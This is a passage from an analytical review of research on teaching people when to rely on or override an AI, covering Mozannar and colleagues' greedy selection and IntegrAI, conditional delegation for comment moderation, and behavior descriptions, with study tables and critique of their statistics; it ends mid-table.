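This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the largest available gain at each step and never reverses a choice. It selects no examples for regions where the person's habit already leads to the right decision. Coverage and error ratio, by contrast, would score a failure region the same whether or not users were already wary of it.

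A consistency constraint keeps the regions easy to understand. At least a share *α* of the cases in a region must have the same better decision as the example at its center:

(cases *j* with *K*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) > *γ* and *rⱼ* = *rᵢ*) ÷ (all cases *j* with *K*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) > *γ*) ≥ *α*.

With *α* = 1, every region is perfectly consistent. With *α* = 0, the constraint disappears.

For *α* = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let *L*(∅) be the person's loss without teaching, *L*(*D\**) her loss after the best possible set of *m* examples, and *L*(*Dₘ*) her loss after the greedy set of the same size. Then

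*L*(*Dₘ*) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) *L*(*D\**) + (1/*e*) *L*(∅),

where 1/*e* is about 0.37. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set would bring. If a person's habit led to 40 errors and the best set would cut them to 20, the greedy set would leave at most 27.

The proof depends on diminishing returns. When regions are perfectly consistent, all the examples that come to mind for a given case in the dataset agree and are right. Each new example then corrects the decisions in its own region, but it adds less if other examples already cover part of that region. For problems of this type, the greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible gain. When *α* is below 1, a new example can outvote a correct lesson and make some decisions worse, so the proof no longer holds. Mozannar and colleagues also show that a more general version of the problem is NP-hard,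 so a fast method that always finds the best set is unlikely to exist.

Perfect consistency is a demanding requirement for a real AI. In the 100-case example, the AI gets 8 of the 20 cases in the failure region right, and for those 8 the better decision is to use its answer. No region that contains all 20 cases could pass with *α* above 0.6. With *α* = 1, the algorithm would have to divide the region into small ones that contain only errors, which a person could hardly recognize and which might include correct answers on new cases. The guarantee also covers only the cases used for the selection, and it assumes that the person adopts exactly the threshold the algorithm chose.

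### The lesson

Nobody can directly set the threshold another person uses, so the lesson is meant to convey it. Mozannar and colleagues teach each example in four stages.

1. The person answers the question.
2. She finds out whether her answer and the AI's were right.
3. She sees a description of the region, with its general features and two contrasting cases. One is the least similar case that still belongs to the region. The other lies just outside it, and there the better decision is the opposite one.
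4. She writes a rule in her own words that says what the region is and what to do there.

The lesson includes feedback and writing because education research has found that both help students learn. The written rules also let the researchers check what each person learned.

### The experiment

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. They compared greedy selection with random examples, the centers of clusters and examples chosen by LIME, a method that identifies the features most important to a model. The simulations supported the greedy method. But simulated people learn by rules the researchers set, so only an experiment with real people could show whether people learn from the examples.

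In that experiment, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, which usually required combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one supporting sentence from each passage, but never the one that contained the answer. This made the questions harder and gave people a reason to use the AI.

The researchers had planned to use a real AI, one of the best models on this task at the time, but they found only a few small failure regions when they analyzed its errors. They therefore simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. This let them check whether people had learned the right lesson. It also gave the method close to ideal conditions, because the simulated failure regions were large and perfectly consistent, unlike those of the real model.

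The longer version of the paper, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), reports results for 150 crowd workers in three groups of 50. One group learned from examples selected by the greedy algorithm, another learned from examples selected with LIME, and the third had no teaching. The lessons had 9 questions and the test had 15. The researchers scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. For example, if the right answer is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" scores 80 out of 100.

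| | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 46.7 |
| Workers without teaching | 57.6 |
| Workers taught with greedy selection | 58.2 |
| – those who wrote accurate lessons | 62.8 |
| – those who wrote inaccurate lessons | 53.5 |

Teaching made almost no difference overall. But the untaught workers could see the AI's answers, which may have helped them, since a person can often check a proposed answer against the passage. A fair comparison would have given both groups the same information during the test.

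The taught workers did better than the untaught ones on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI. If the taught workers had learned where the AI fails, they should have done better on the questions they left to it. The untaught workers may have done better there because they could reject an answer that looked wrong. The taught workers' higher score on the questions they answered themselves may also reflect easier questions rather than better answers, because workers chose which questions to answer.

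The clearest result is that 25 of the 50 workers taught with greedy selection wrote accurate lessons about where the AI fails, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME's examples. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few percent of the time. Still, half of the workers taught with greedy selection missed the pattern, even though the AI's errors were extremely regular.

### Did accurate lessons improve decisions?

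The 9.3-point gap between workers with accurate and inaccurate lessons doesn't establish that a good mental model leads to good decisions, because workers were grouped by what they wrote rather than at random. A careful reader is more likely both to spot the pattern in the AI's errors and to answer questions about Wikipedia correctly. Differences in effort could also contribute to the gap, because a worker who rushed through the lesson probably rushed through the test.

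Two explanations fit the scores. One is that accurate lessons raised workers' scores from about 58 to 63 and wrong lessons lowered them from about 58 to 53. The other is that the lessons had no effect. In that case, the stronger half of the workers would have scored about 63 anyway and the weaker half about 53, and an untaught group with the same mix of people would also average about 58. The near-tie between the taught and untaught groups doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would occur under both.

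The first account is plausible, because a worker who wrongly concludes that the AI fails on sports will answer those questions herself and lose any benefit from the AI's help. To find out how much of the gap comes from the lessons, researchers could measure everyone's skill before the teaching and compare workers of equal skill. A better method would be to give accurate lessons to randomly chosen workers.

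### Does careful selection matter?

The evidence is mixed. Selected reviews were no better than random ones in the study by Lai and colleagues, but greedy selection led to more accurate lessons than LIME did in the experiment with the simulated AI. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) later compared ways of finding the regions on four real datasets by calculating the error rate of a team that followed the advice for ten regions perfectly. The table compares the greedy algorithm, without the consistency constraint, with Domino and k-means, a standard clustering method.

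| Task | Greedy selection | K-means | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding traffic lights in blurred images | 18.9% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU) | 46.1% | 45.3% | 48.1% |
| Judging the sentiment of texts | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Detecting people in photographs | 23.8% | 23.2% | 22.7% |

Greedy selection was never clearly better than k-means, which ignores the person's habits. But the calculation started from random habits, so the greedy method had little chance to benefit from knowing them. The calculation also leaves out how hard it is for people to learn the regions. If half of users misunderstand the examples, as in the earlier experiment, better teaching may help more than choosing better regions.

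### Examples at the moment of decision

One way to avoid relying on users' memory is to show examples next to each new case. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) did this with an image classifier in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They too chose the examples with a model of the learner, picking the four images most likely to lead this simulated person to the same label as the classifier. In one case, the classifier mistook a barn with a weathervane for a flagpole. Participants saw two barns and two flagpoles, along with maps of the image areas that influenced the classifier, and predicted which label it had chosen.

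Without help, participants mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they would, and they correctly predicted only 32.5% of its mistakes. The examples and maps together raised this to 44.0%, but lowered participants' accuracy on cases the classifier got right from 85.3% to 78.9%. Their overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but the researchers had chosen the images so that the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of them. If the same two changes carried over to a classifier that erred on fewer than about 36% of cases, as most systems in use do, overall accuracy would fall.

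Examples can also make wrong advice more convincing. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's suggestions: showing examples and highlighting features. Examples helped people rely on the AI when it was right. When it was wrong, people who saw examples were worse at sticking to their own judgment than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. This fits their purpose, which is to explain the AI's answer. A teaching example can instead show a case where the AI fails.

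### Checking what people have learned

The greedy algorithm selects the whole lesson in advance, so it cannot respond to a misunderstanding with another example, as a human teacher would. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a system that tests the learner during the lesson, uses the answers to update its estimate of what she believes, and picks the next demonstration accordingly. Compared with a baseline, this reduced the gap between participants' test answers and the best answers by 43%. The participants were learning how an AI agent chooses its actions, not where it errs, so the method still needs a test on failure regions. It seems well suited to them, since a worker who had written a wrong rule could get a counterexample before the test began.

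In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues addressed the same problem by having a language model write the lessons, so users no longer had to work out the pattern themselves.

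## Teaching with automatically learned rules

In the experiment with the simulated AI, half of the workers who studied well-chosen examples still wrote down the wrong lesson. A designer can avoid this by giving users the lesson itself as an integration rule, a statement of whether to use or ignore the AI in a particular kind of case, such as "Ignore the AI on highways at night." A person who has watched the AI work can write the rule, or a program can derive it by comparing the AI's record with people's.

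### Rules that people write

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people write rules for an AI before it went into use. In conditional delegation, a person decides in advance the only kinds of cases the AI may act on. This suits work with too many small decisions for anyone to check each one, such as moderating website comments. When the researchers let a version of their model report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless ones.

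Reddit moderators use AutoModerator, which can report every comment that contains a listed word. A conditional delegation rule reports the comment only if the model also classifies it as toxic, so moderators can list words that would flag too many harmless comments on their own. For example, "you" appears in many harmless comments, but the model was good at detecting whether it was part of a personal attack.

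In the experiment, 240 crowd workers each had to choose at least ten words. They could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. Three groups saw how the model classified each comment, and a fourth wrote AutoModerator-style rules without the model. No group saw the correct labels, because moderators who adopt a model often have none. Half of the workers wrote rules for Wikipedia comments like those the model had learned from, and half for Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate.

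The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. The workers' rules made the model significantly more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, the rules and the model together were also more precise than the AutoModerator-style rules. On Reddit they weren't, partly because a few insults there are so reliably toxic that reporting every comment containing them works at least as well. Precision also doesn't count toxic comments that contain none of the chosen words, and most workers chose only about ten. The study is therefore good evidence that untrained people can recognize where a model is trustworthy, but weaker evidence that moderation as a whole would improve.

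One group also saw a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the model. These workers wrote rules faster than those who saw only the model's classifications, but on Reddit their rules, taken together, were less precise. They seem to have taken words from the list without checking them. One common swear word worked well as a rule on Wikipedia but poorly on Reddit, where people also use it in harmless comments.

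A person who writes rules by hand must think of each candidate rule, and rules based on keywords don't work for photographs. IntegrAI, the method Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns its rules from data and works for both images and text.

### What people do without training

IntegrAI starts with data on how people behave before they are taught about the AI. For each case, it needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether a person who can see the AI's answer uses it, which shows their habit of relying on the AI. In the studies, participants could press a "Use AI Answer" button, and each press counted as reliance. The instructions were to press it only if the AI had helped, so reaching the same answer alone didn't count.

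These data are expensive to collect. In a task with blurred road photographs, 25 participants provided answers for 400 of about 10,000 images. Mozannar and colleagues trained two statistical models on those 400 images, one to predict people's answers and one to predict when they would use the AI. They used the predictions in place of human data for the other images, so most of the human behavior behind the rules was estimated.

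A region is worth teaching if following its rule would lead to fewer errors than the old habit does. For a region *N*, the gain is

*G*(*N*) = Σ (*ℓᵢ*(habit) − *ℓᵢ*(rule)), summed over the cases *i* in *N*,

where *ℓᵢ* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of highways at night. People get 80 right on their own, and the AI gets 60 right. If people use the AI on half of them at random, they get about 70 right, so the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of 10. If they always used the AI, the gain would be 20. If they already ignored it, the gain would be zero.

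In the calculation, a person can only use the AI's answer as it is or decide without it. In practice, people also check the AI's answer against what they see. Mozannar and colleagues left this third option for future work.

### Finding the regions

The earlier greedy method built each region around an actual case and judged similarity in one fixed way. IntegrAI can place the center anywhere in the embedding space, and it learns which features matter for each region. A case belongs to a region if

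‖*w* ∘ (*zᵢ* − *c*)‖ < *γ*,

where *zᵢ* is the embedding of the case together with the AI's output, *c* is the center and *γ* is the radius. The symbol ∘ means that each number in the difference is multiplied by its own weight in *w*. Because *zᵢ* includes the AI's output, a region can depend on what the AI answered as well as on what the image contains.

For example, suppose a photograph differs from the center by 0.3 on a number that reflects darkness and by 2 on one that reflects weather. If both weights are 1, the distance is about 2.0, and a radius of 0.5 excludes the photograph. If the weight for weather drops to 0.1, the distance is only 0.36 and the photograph belongs. The region now covers dark roads in almost any weather. (The numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.)

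Like the greedy method, the algorithm adds regions one at a time.

1. For every case, compute how much "use the AI" or "ignore the AI" would improve on the simulated person's current decision.
2. Search for the center, radius and weights with the largest total gain, once for each of the two rules, and take the better result.
3. Add the region if its gain reaches a set minimum.
4. Update the simulated person's decisions and start again, until there are enough regions.

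When a case lies in several regions, the rule that most of them share applies. The designer also limits the size of the regions, to between 1% and 20% of the data in one set of tests, and sets a minimum consistency. Consistency again means the share of cases for which the region's rule is the better choice, but IntegrAI counts "use the AI" as better only when the AI is right and the person is wrong. A high threshold can therefore exclude useful rules. In a region of marketing questions that the researchers later taught, the AI was right 92% of the time and people 40%. Because people got 40% of the questions right, at most 60% can count in favor of using the AI, so a threshold of 80% would exclude that rule even though it is clearly useful.

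During the search, the algorithm treats the limits as penalties, so a region can break one slightly if the gain is large enough. The algorithm also replaces each region's sharp edge with a gradual one so that it can improve the region in small steps, much as a neural network learns. The search can get stuck on a mediocre region, so the algorithm tries several starting points. The 63% guarantee for the earlier greedy method doesn't apply to this search.

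### Putting a region into words

A region is only a set of numbers, so a language model has to describe it in words. Each case first needs a short text, such as a caption. The model, GPT-3.5 in this project, receives the captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and five from outside, with instructions to summarize the inside cases in a way that contrasts them with the outside ones.

The program then looks for the cases that fit the draft description worst. It embeds the description and finds the most similar case outside the region, which the description probably covers by mistake, and the least similar case inside the region, which the description probably misses. It adds both cases to the examples and requests a new description.

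Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of car-free highways at night. The first draft mentions highways, night and several kinds of weather, but not the empty road, because captions don't record the absence of cars. The search then finds a city street at night with many cars, which is outside the region but similar to the draft, and a plain highway at night, which is inside the region. The next draft contrasts clear highways with busy city streets. After one more round, the description is "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

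A test on 73 kinds of object gives some idea of how much each part of the program contributes. The program saw only the captions of a group of photographs and had to name the object they had in common. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, its answers scored 67 with no revision, 66 after five rounds and 68 after ten. SEAL, an earlier tool that also names clusters with a language model, scored 44. Without examples from outside the region, the program described a group of apple pictures as "fruit", and its score fell to 65. All these scores except SEAL's are within the margin of error of one another, so the repeated search for counterexamples made little measurable difference. It may matter more for complicated regions such as the empty highway, but these are also harder to score automatically.

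### The card and the lesson

Users first practice on a few cases without the AI, then see a human-AI card, a one-page summary of the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and what it was trained to do. The card also lists the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the broad groups of cases on which the AI does better or worse than usual.

For the road photographs, the task was to say whether a blurred image contained a traffic light. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%. The AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none. A user can't tell which of these three figures applies to an image without already knowing whether it contains a traffic light. She can only conclude that the AI tends to miss lights when there are few of them. Other figures were easier to apply, such as 83% for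 images without cars. The researchers listed every group whose accuracy differed from the average at the usual significance level and did not correct for the number of groups they had tried, so a few of the differences may be due to chance.

After seeing the card, the person completes one lesson for each region. The first two steps resemble those of the earlier method. She answers a case from the region, with the option of using the AI's answer, and then finds out whether she and the AI were right. In the third step, she sees the rule instead of having to write one herself. The screen also shows the description of the region, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of other cases from it. At the end, she repeats every lesson in which she answered wrongly.

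The rules can also appear later, while the person is working. When a new case falls into one of the regions, the region's description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI appear next to the AI's answer, so the person doesn't have to remember the rules or work out which one applies.

### Tests without people

Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with greedy selection, k-means and Domino. IntegrAI was clearly best only on traffic lights, where its error rate was 17.8%, about one point below the others. It tied with k-means on exam questions, matched Domino on detecting people (22.6%), and did no better than the rest on sentiment (20.2%). In three of the four tests, the simulated person made errors completely at random, so there were no human weak spots to find.

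Mozannar and colleagues also planted regions in which a simulated AI or a simulated person was unusually good or bad, and checked whether the algorithms could recover them. A random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The conference paper reports 0.41 for IntegrAI on exam questions, but only 0.06 and 0.08 on the two collections of photographs. A longer version of the paper, which used different settings, reports 0.17, 0.02 and 0.07. IntegrAI usually did better than the alternatives, but none of the methods came close to recovering the planted regions in photographs. Its regions can still reduce errors, because a rule can be right more often than a person's habit without following the true boundary exactly.

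### The traffic-light study

The traffic-light study had four groups of 50 online participants, each of whom judged 20 blurred images per condition. One group worked both alone and with the AI, without lessons. Another had the IntegrAI lessons, then worked both with and without recommendations. A third had lessons that used regions found by Domino, and a fourth had no lessons but saw the recommendations. Everyone saw the card, as MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* also reports, so "no lessons" in the table means the card alone. The p-values compare each row with people who used the AI without lessons and are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

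| Traffic lights | Accuracy | Adjusted p | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 0.272 | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 0.455 | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | – | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Domino lessons | 80.4% | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
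| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |

The IntegrAI lessons raised team accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only significant improvement in the table, and participants who had them also decided faster. These participants reached 82.6% accuracy, higher than the AI alone and people alone, which would be complementarity, but the researchers didn't test either difference. The lead over people alone is 4.1 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so it could be due to chance.

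Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from what people learned about the regions and not just from practice, because the Domino lessons didn't help significantly. But they compared each kind of lesson only with no lessons. The two kinds differ by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Domino lessons also stopped after the second step, so those participants practiced and got feedback but never saw a rule or a description. If the IntegrAI lessons really are better, the study can't show whether the reason is better regions, the written rules or the galleries of examples.

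The wording of the rules probably contributed little to the result, because only one or two of the ten descriptions picked out a recognizable kind of scene. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several others were just as broad. The researchers had used an earlier instruction to the language model, which they say works slightly worse than the one they now recommend. The highway rule in the paper's overview is only an illustration. In a screenshot from the real study, the rule for "mostly highways at night" in clear weather was to rely on the AI.

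Participants may instead have learned from the cases and the feedback. When asked afterwards how they had decided, those who had the IntegrAI lessons more often mentioned using the AI when visibility was poor, and some said they considered the type of road or whether there were cars. Those without lessons mostly said they trusted their own eyes and used the AI when in doubt. A language model produced these summaries by comparing the two sets of answers, so they are only suggestive, but the group with lessons did press the button more often.

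Recommendations had a large effect on participants' behavior but no clear benefit. When they appeared after the lessons, participants used the AI's answer on two-thirds of the images instead of a quarter. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the AI's own 79.0%, which is about what one would expect if they mostly relied on the AI.

### The exam-question study

The second study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Mozannar and colleagues picked 14 subjects: five where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse and four in between. Participants saw GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation, and they answered 15 questions in each condition. The lessons covered the seven regions with the highest gains. To save money, the researchers left out the Domino lessons.

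| Exam questions | Accuracy | Adjusted p | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% | 0.230 | – | – |
| Person alone | 52.8% | below 0.001 | – | 30.6 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 75.0% | – | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| IntegrAI lessons | 74.4% | 0.792 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 73.7% | 0.747 | 34.5% | 22.9 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 0.101 | 34.2% | 29.5 |

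People did much better with the AI's help, but the lessons did not improve their results further. People who saw only the recommendations did about five points worse than those who had neither lessons nor recommendations, and they took six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call this effect weakly significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons.

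Mozannar told MIT News that people who get only recommendations seem to become confused, and that they don't like being told what to do. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the traffic-light study, where the group given only recommendations scored 81.4%, higher than the group with neither. The quality of the recommendations could also matter. A screenshot in the conference paper by Mozannar and colleagues shows a question about which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen a gap between the teeth over options such as a favorite color, but the recommendation was to ignore the AI because it was often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics".

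### Why the lessons did not help

One of the researchers' explanations is that GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone. When the AI is so much better, there are few kinds of question on which a person should overrule it. The accuracies on the card give a rough idea of how few. GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time in three of the 14 subjects: global facts (42%), machine learning (43%) and moral scenarios (44%). Suppose people get half of those questions right, which is their average on the card, and each subject is equally common. Someone who followed the AI in every subject except these three would then score only about 1.5 percentage points higher than someone who always followed it. The standard error of a difference between two groups in this study is about 2.4 points, so the study would be unlikely to detect such a small gain.

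The researchers also point to the explanations that came with the answers. In the conference paper, they blame "convincing" explanations, which presumably led people to accept wrong answers. In the longer version and in a talk about the paper, Mozannar and colleagues instead stress that GPT-3.5 often expressed doubt. It wrote, for example, that it could not give an answer because the question didn't specify which president it meant. A reader who sees this knows to be careful without any lesson. Both effects could occur on different questions. The study can't show how large either one was, because every participant who had the AI's help saw the explanations.

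The card is a further reason, and it applies more to this study than to the other one. It listed GPT-3.5's accuracy in eight subjects or groups of subjects, from 42% for global facts to 86% for psychology and sociology. A question's subject is usually easy to recognize, unlike the number of traffic lights in a blurred photograph. Participants without lessons had therefore already read most of what the lessons taught. The lessons even left out some of the card's information, since none of the descriptions IntegrAI produced for this study mentions machine learning or moral scenarios. Because every group using the AI saw the card, the comparison measures only what the lessons added to it, not whether people benefit from knowing GPT-3.5's weak subjects. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the card may explain why teams without lessons did about as well as the better of their two members.

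Stringham and colleagues, who later re-examined the result, note that researchers had tried the whole procedure with users on only one pairing of language model and task, GPT-3.5 on MMLU. GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date. Knowing its weak subjects doesn't help people who work with a current model, and they have even less to gain from rules about when to overrule a model that is better in nearly every subject.

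A new model also means collecting much of the data again. The answers people gave without the AI remain valid, but the AI's answers have changed, and people's habits of using it may have changed. Mozannar told MIT News that training has to keep up with both changes, and that the amount of available data is the method's biggest limitation. He and his colleagues hope to use unlabeled data and to teach fewer regions without leaving out the important ones. They also plan larger studies of the long-term effects, since participants in both experiments took the test right after the lessons.

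## Showing accuracy descriptions for specific kinds of case

A behavior description is a written statement of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. The user decides how to act on it, whereas IntegrAI's recommendations were instructions to use or ignore the AI on the case at hand. Cabrera and colleagues, who introduced the term, give the examples of a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning program that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. A description can appear beside the AI's output whenever a case of that kind comes up, or only during training or the first few uses.

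### Three design principles

Cabrera and colleagues drew three principles from earlier research. A description should be actionable, helping the user decide both whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. It should be simple, because people learn simple error patterns more easily and too much detail about a model can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. It should also be significant, covering only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore alerts that appear all the time.

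The mountain-climbing description meets the first two principles, and also the third if the program captions many outdoor photographs. A user who sees the word "skiing" knows what to check and what the right caption probably is. The researchers also give the example that a captioning system "can produce run-on sentences". This description is simple but does badly on the other two principles, because it doesn't identify the captions likely to be wrong, and the flaw is minor and easy to see.

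Percentages need careful wording too. The spam figure could mean that the filter flags 53% of all marketing emails by mistake, or that 53% of the marketing emails it flags are harmless. Someone looking at a flagged email needs the second number.

### The experiment

Cabrera and colleagues tested the idea with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, and identifying ten species of bird. The hotel reviews came from the same Chicago collection that Lai and colleagues used. For each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with behavior descriptions. Each of the nine groups started with 25 people, and the researchers later excluded 16 people in total, mostly for failing an attention check.

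Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its error rate. It was right on 95% of the 20 cases in the main group, which came from the whole dataset. It did much worse on the other two groups, which had five cases each.

| Task | First described group (AI 40% accurate) | Second described group (AI 20% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
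| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The descriptions appeared only on these ten cases. They were statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" for the reviews and "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" for the images.

Workers who had the AI were told that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73.3%. Cabrera and colleagues wanted an AI that people would have reason to use, but a test with a true average of 90% and two groups of cases where the AI was very weak would have taken too long. The mismatch was the same with and without descriptions, so it shouldn't favor either group of workers. However, people were given cases the AI handled badly far more often than the stated average implied.

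Showing the right description might also be harder in a real system. A program can count exclamation marks, but it can identify a photograph of a woodpecker only by the AI's own label. Descriptions triggered by that label would work only if the AI rarely labeled woodpeckers as anything else.

### Effects on accuracy

The table shows which differences were significant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

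| Comparison | Fake reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with descriptions against no AI, all cases | 6 to 22 points higher | Not significant | 0 to 16 points higher |
| AI with descriptions against AI only, all cases | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| – main group | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| – first described group | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
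| – second described group | Not significant | Not significant | Higher with descriptions |

Workers in the first row had both an AI and descriptions, so that row combines the effects of both. Only the comparison with "AI only" isolates the effect of the descriptions, and it showed no significant difference in overall accuracy on any task. The descriptions may still have helped. With about 23 people in each group, only a difference of around 8 points or more would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 4 or 5 points.

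*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, somewhat overstates the study's results. It cites the study as showing better error checking and more appropriate reliance "across three domains". It rightly adds that evidence on such targeted information is limited.

On the satellite images, people without AI got about 90% right. An AI that was right 73.3% of the time could do little to help them, and they noticed its mistakes without any description. Only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people with the AI and descriptions scored above both the AI alone and people alone. Their lead over people alone was barely significant (p = 0.048).

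More surprisingly, workers with the AI and descriptions were right on about 70% of the reviews, less than the AI would have scored alone. Workers without AI were right on 56%. With only two possible answers, the opposite of a 20%-accurate AI's answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI in the main group and reversed its answer in both described groups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 cases right, or 87%. But workers with descriptions did no better on the described reviews than people without them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that they didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. If so, the accuracy figure alone wasn't enough for them to act on, and an explicit "the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better.

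### The woodpeckers

The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six described groups, the second group of birds. The three conditions differed there at p = 0.002, which would remain significant after a correction for six tests. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people who had no AI. They could evidently tell the two woodpeckers apart, but they accepted the AI's wrong answers. People who also saw the descriptions were more accurate than those who saw only the answers, so the descriptions prevented overreliance in people who already had the skill to do the task.

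This may also help explain why the descriptions didn't help people judge the reviews. A warning that the AI is probably wrong is most useful to someone who can then find the right answer, and most people can't spot a fake review. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and the descriptions made no significant difference for the wrens either.

### Cases without a description

Cabrera and colleagues also propose that people who see descriptions of an AI's weak spots rely on it more in other cases, and they call this second effect the more consistent one. If the AI's errors seem confined to a few known kinds of case, it looks more dependable on the rest. Because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 cases in the main group, a person's accuracy on those cases is a fair measure of how often they followed the AI.

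The evidence for this effect is weak. People with descriptions did somewhat better on the main group than people with only the AI, but the difference wasn't significant on any task. The published confidence intervals imply a gap of about 7 points for the reviews (between one and two cases out of 20) and about 1 point for the satellite images. In both of these tasks, people with the AI beat people without it on the main group whether or not they had descriptions, which shows the value of an accurate AI rather than of describing its weaknesses.

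If the effect is real, it could also do harm. Every weak group in the experiment had a description, so people could safely treat the absence of one as a good sign. Real lists of failure regions usually have gaps, and users who trust the AI more whenever they see no description will overrely on it in the regions the developers missed.

### Trust and learning

After the 30 cases, workers who had the AI's help rated how helpful it was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to raise all three ratings but found no significant differences. Most people viewed the AI favorably with or without the descriptions. That is mildly reassuring for a company that worries about publicizing its product's flaws, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate drop in ratings.

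People's accuracy rose significantly during the task in only two of the nine groups, those with descriptions on the reviews (0.62 points per case) and on the birds (0.31 points per case). Over 30 cases, these gains come to about 18 and 9 points. On the reviews, people with and without descriptions started with about the same accuracy and then the gap grew, which suggests that people needed time to learn how to use the descriptions.

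Cabrera and colleagues conclude from exploratory analyses that descriptions help people improve faster, but they don't report testing whether the rate of improvement differed between groups. On the birds, they say people with only the AI improved at a similar rate to those who also had descriptions. People with descriptions did have a head start on the birds and the satellite images, which is at least as interesting because it could prevent errors in a user's first days with a system.

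People can also work out failure patterns for themselves. One worker who was given no descriptions wrote that the AI was good at identifying the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. This is more general than either description because it covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

### A figure for every case

Cabrera and colleagues chose their weak groups by hand and simulated the errors. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran a similar experiment with a real classifier. The classifier used census data to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time.

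The researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the classifier would be right, so that they could find its weak spots. A decision tree sorts cases into small groups using simple questions, such as whether someone is over 40. The researchers calculated how often the classifier had been right in each group and showed the group's figure beside every prediction. A user might see that the AI's overall accuracy was 80% and its "accuracy for similar individuals" was 82.5%. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the classifier's errors. One reason may be that they had trained it on the classifier's own training data, on which the classifier made half as many errors as on new cases.

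The 272 participants judged 10 practice cases and then 40 more, with feedback after each. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40. The researchers chose these 8 so that the accuracy figure was below 80% on four, where it was a useful warning, and above 80% on the other four, where it was misleading. The last three columns of the table compare the odds of accepting the AI's answer with the odds for people who saw only the answer. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, for example from 3 to 1 (75% acceptance) to 6 to 1 (86%).

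| What participants saw | Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
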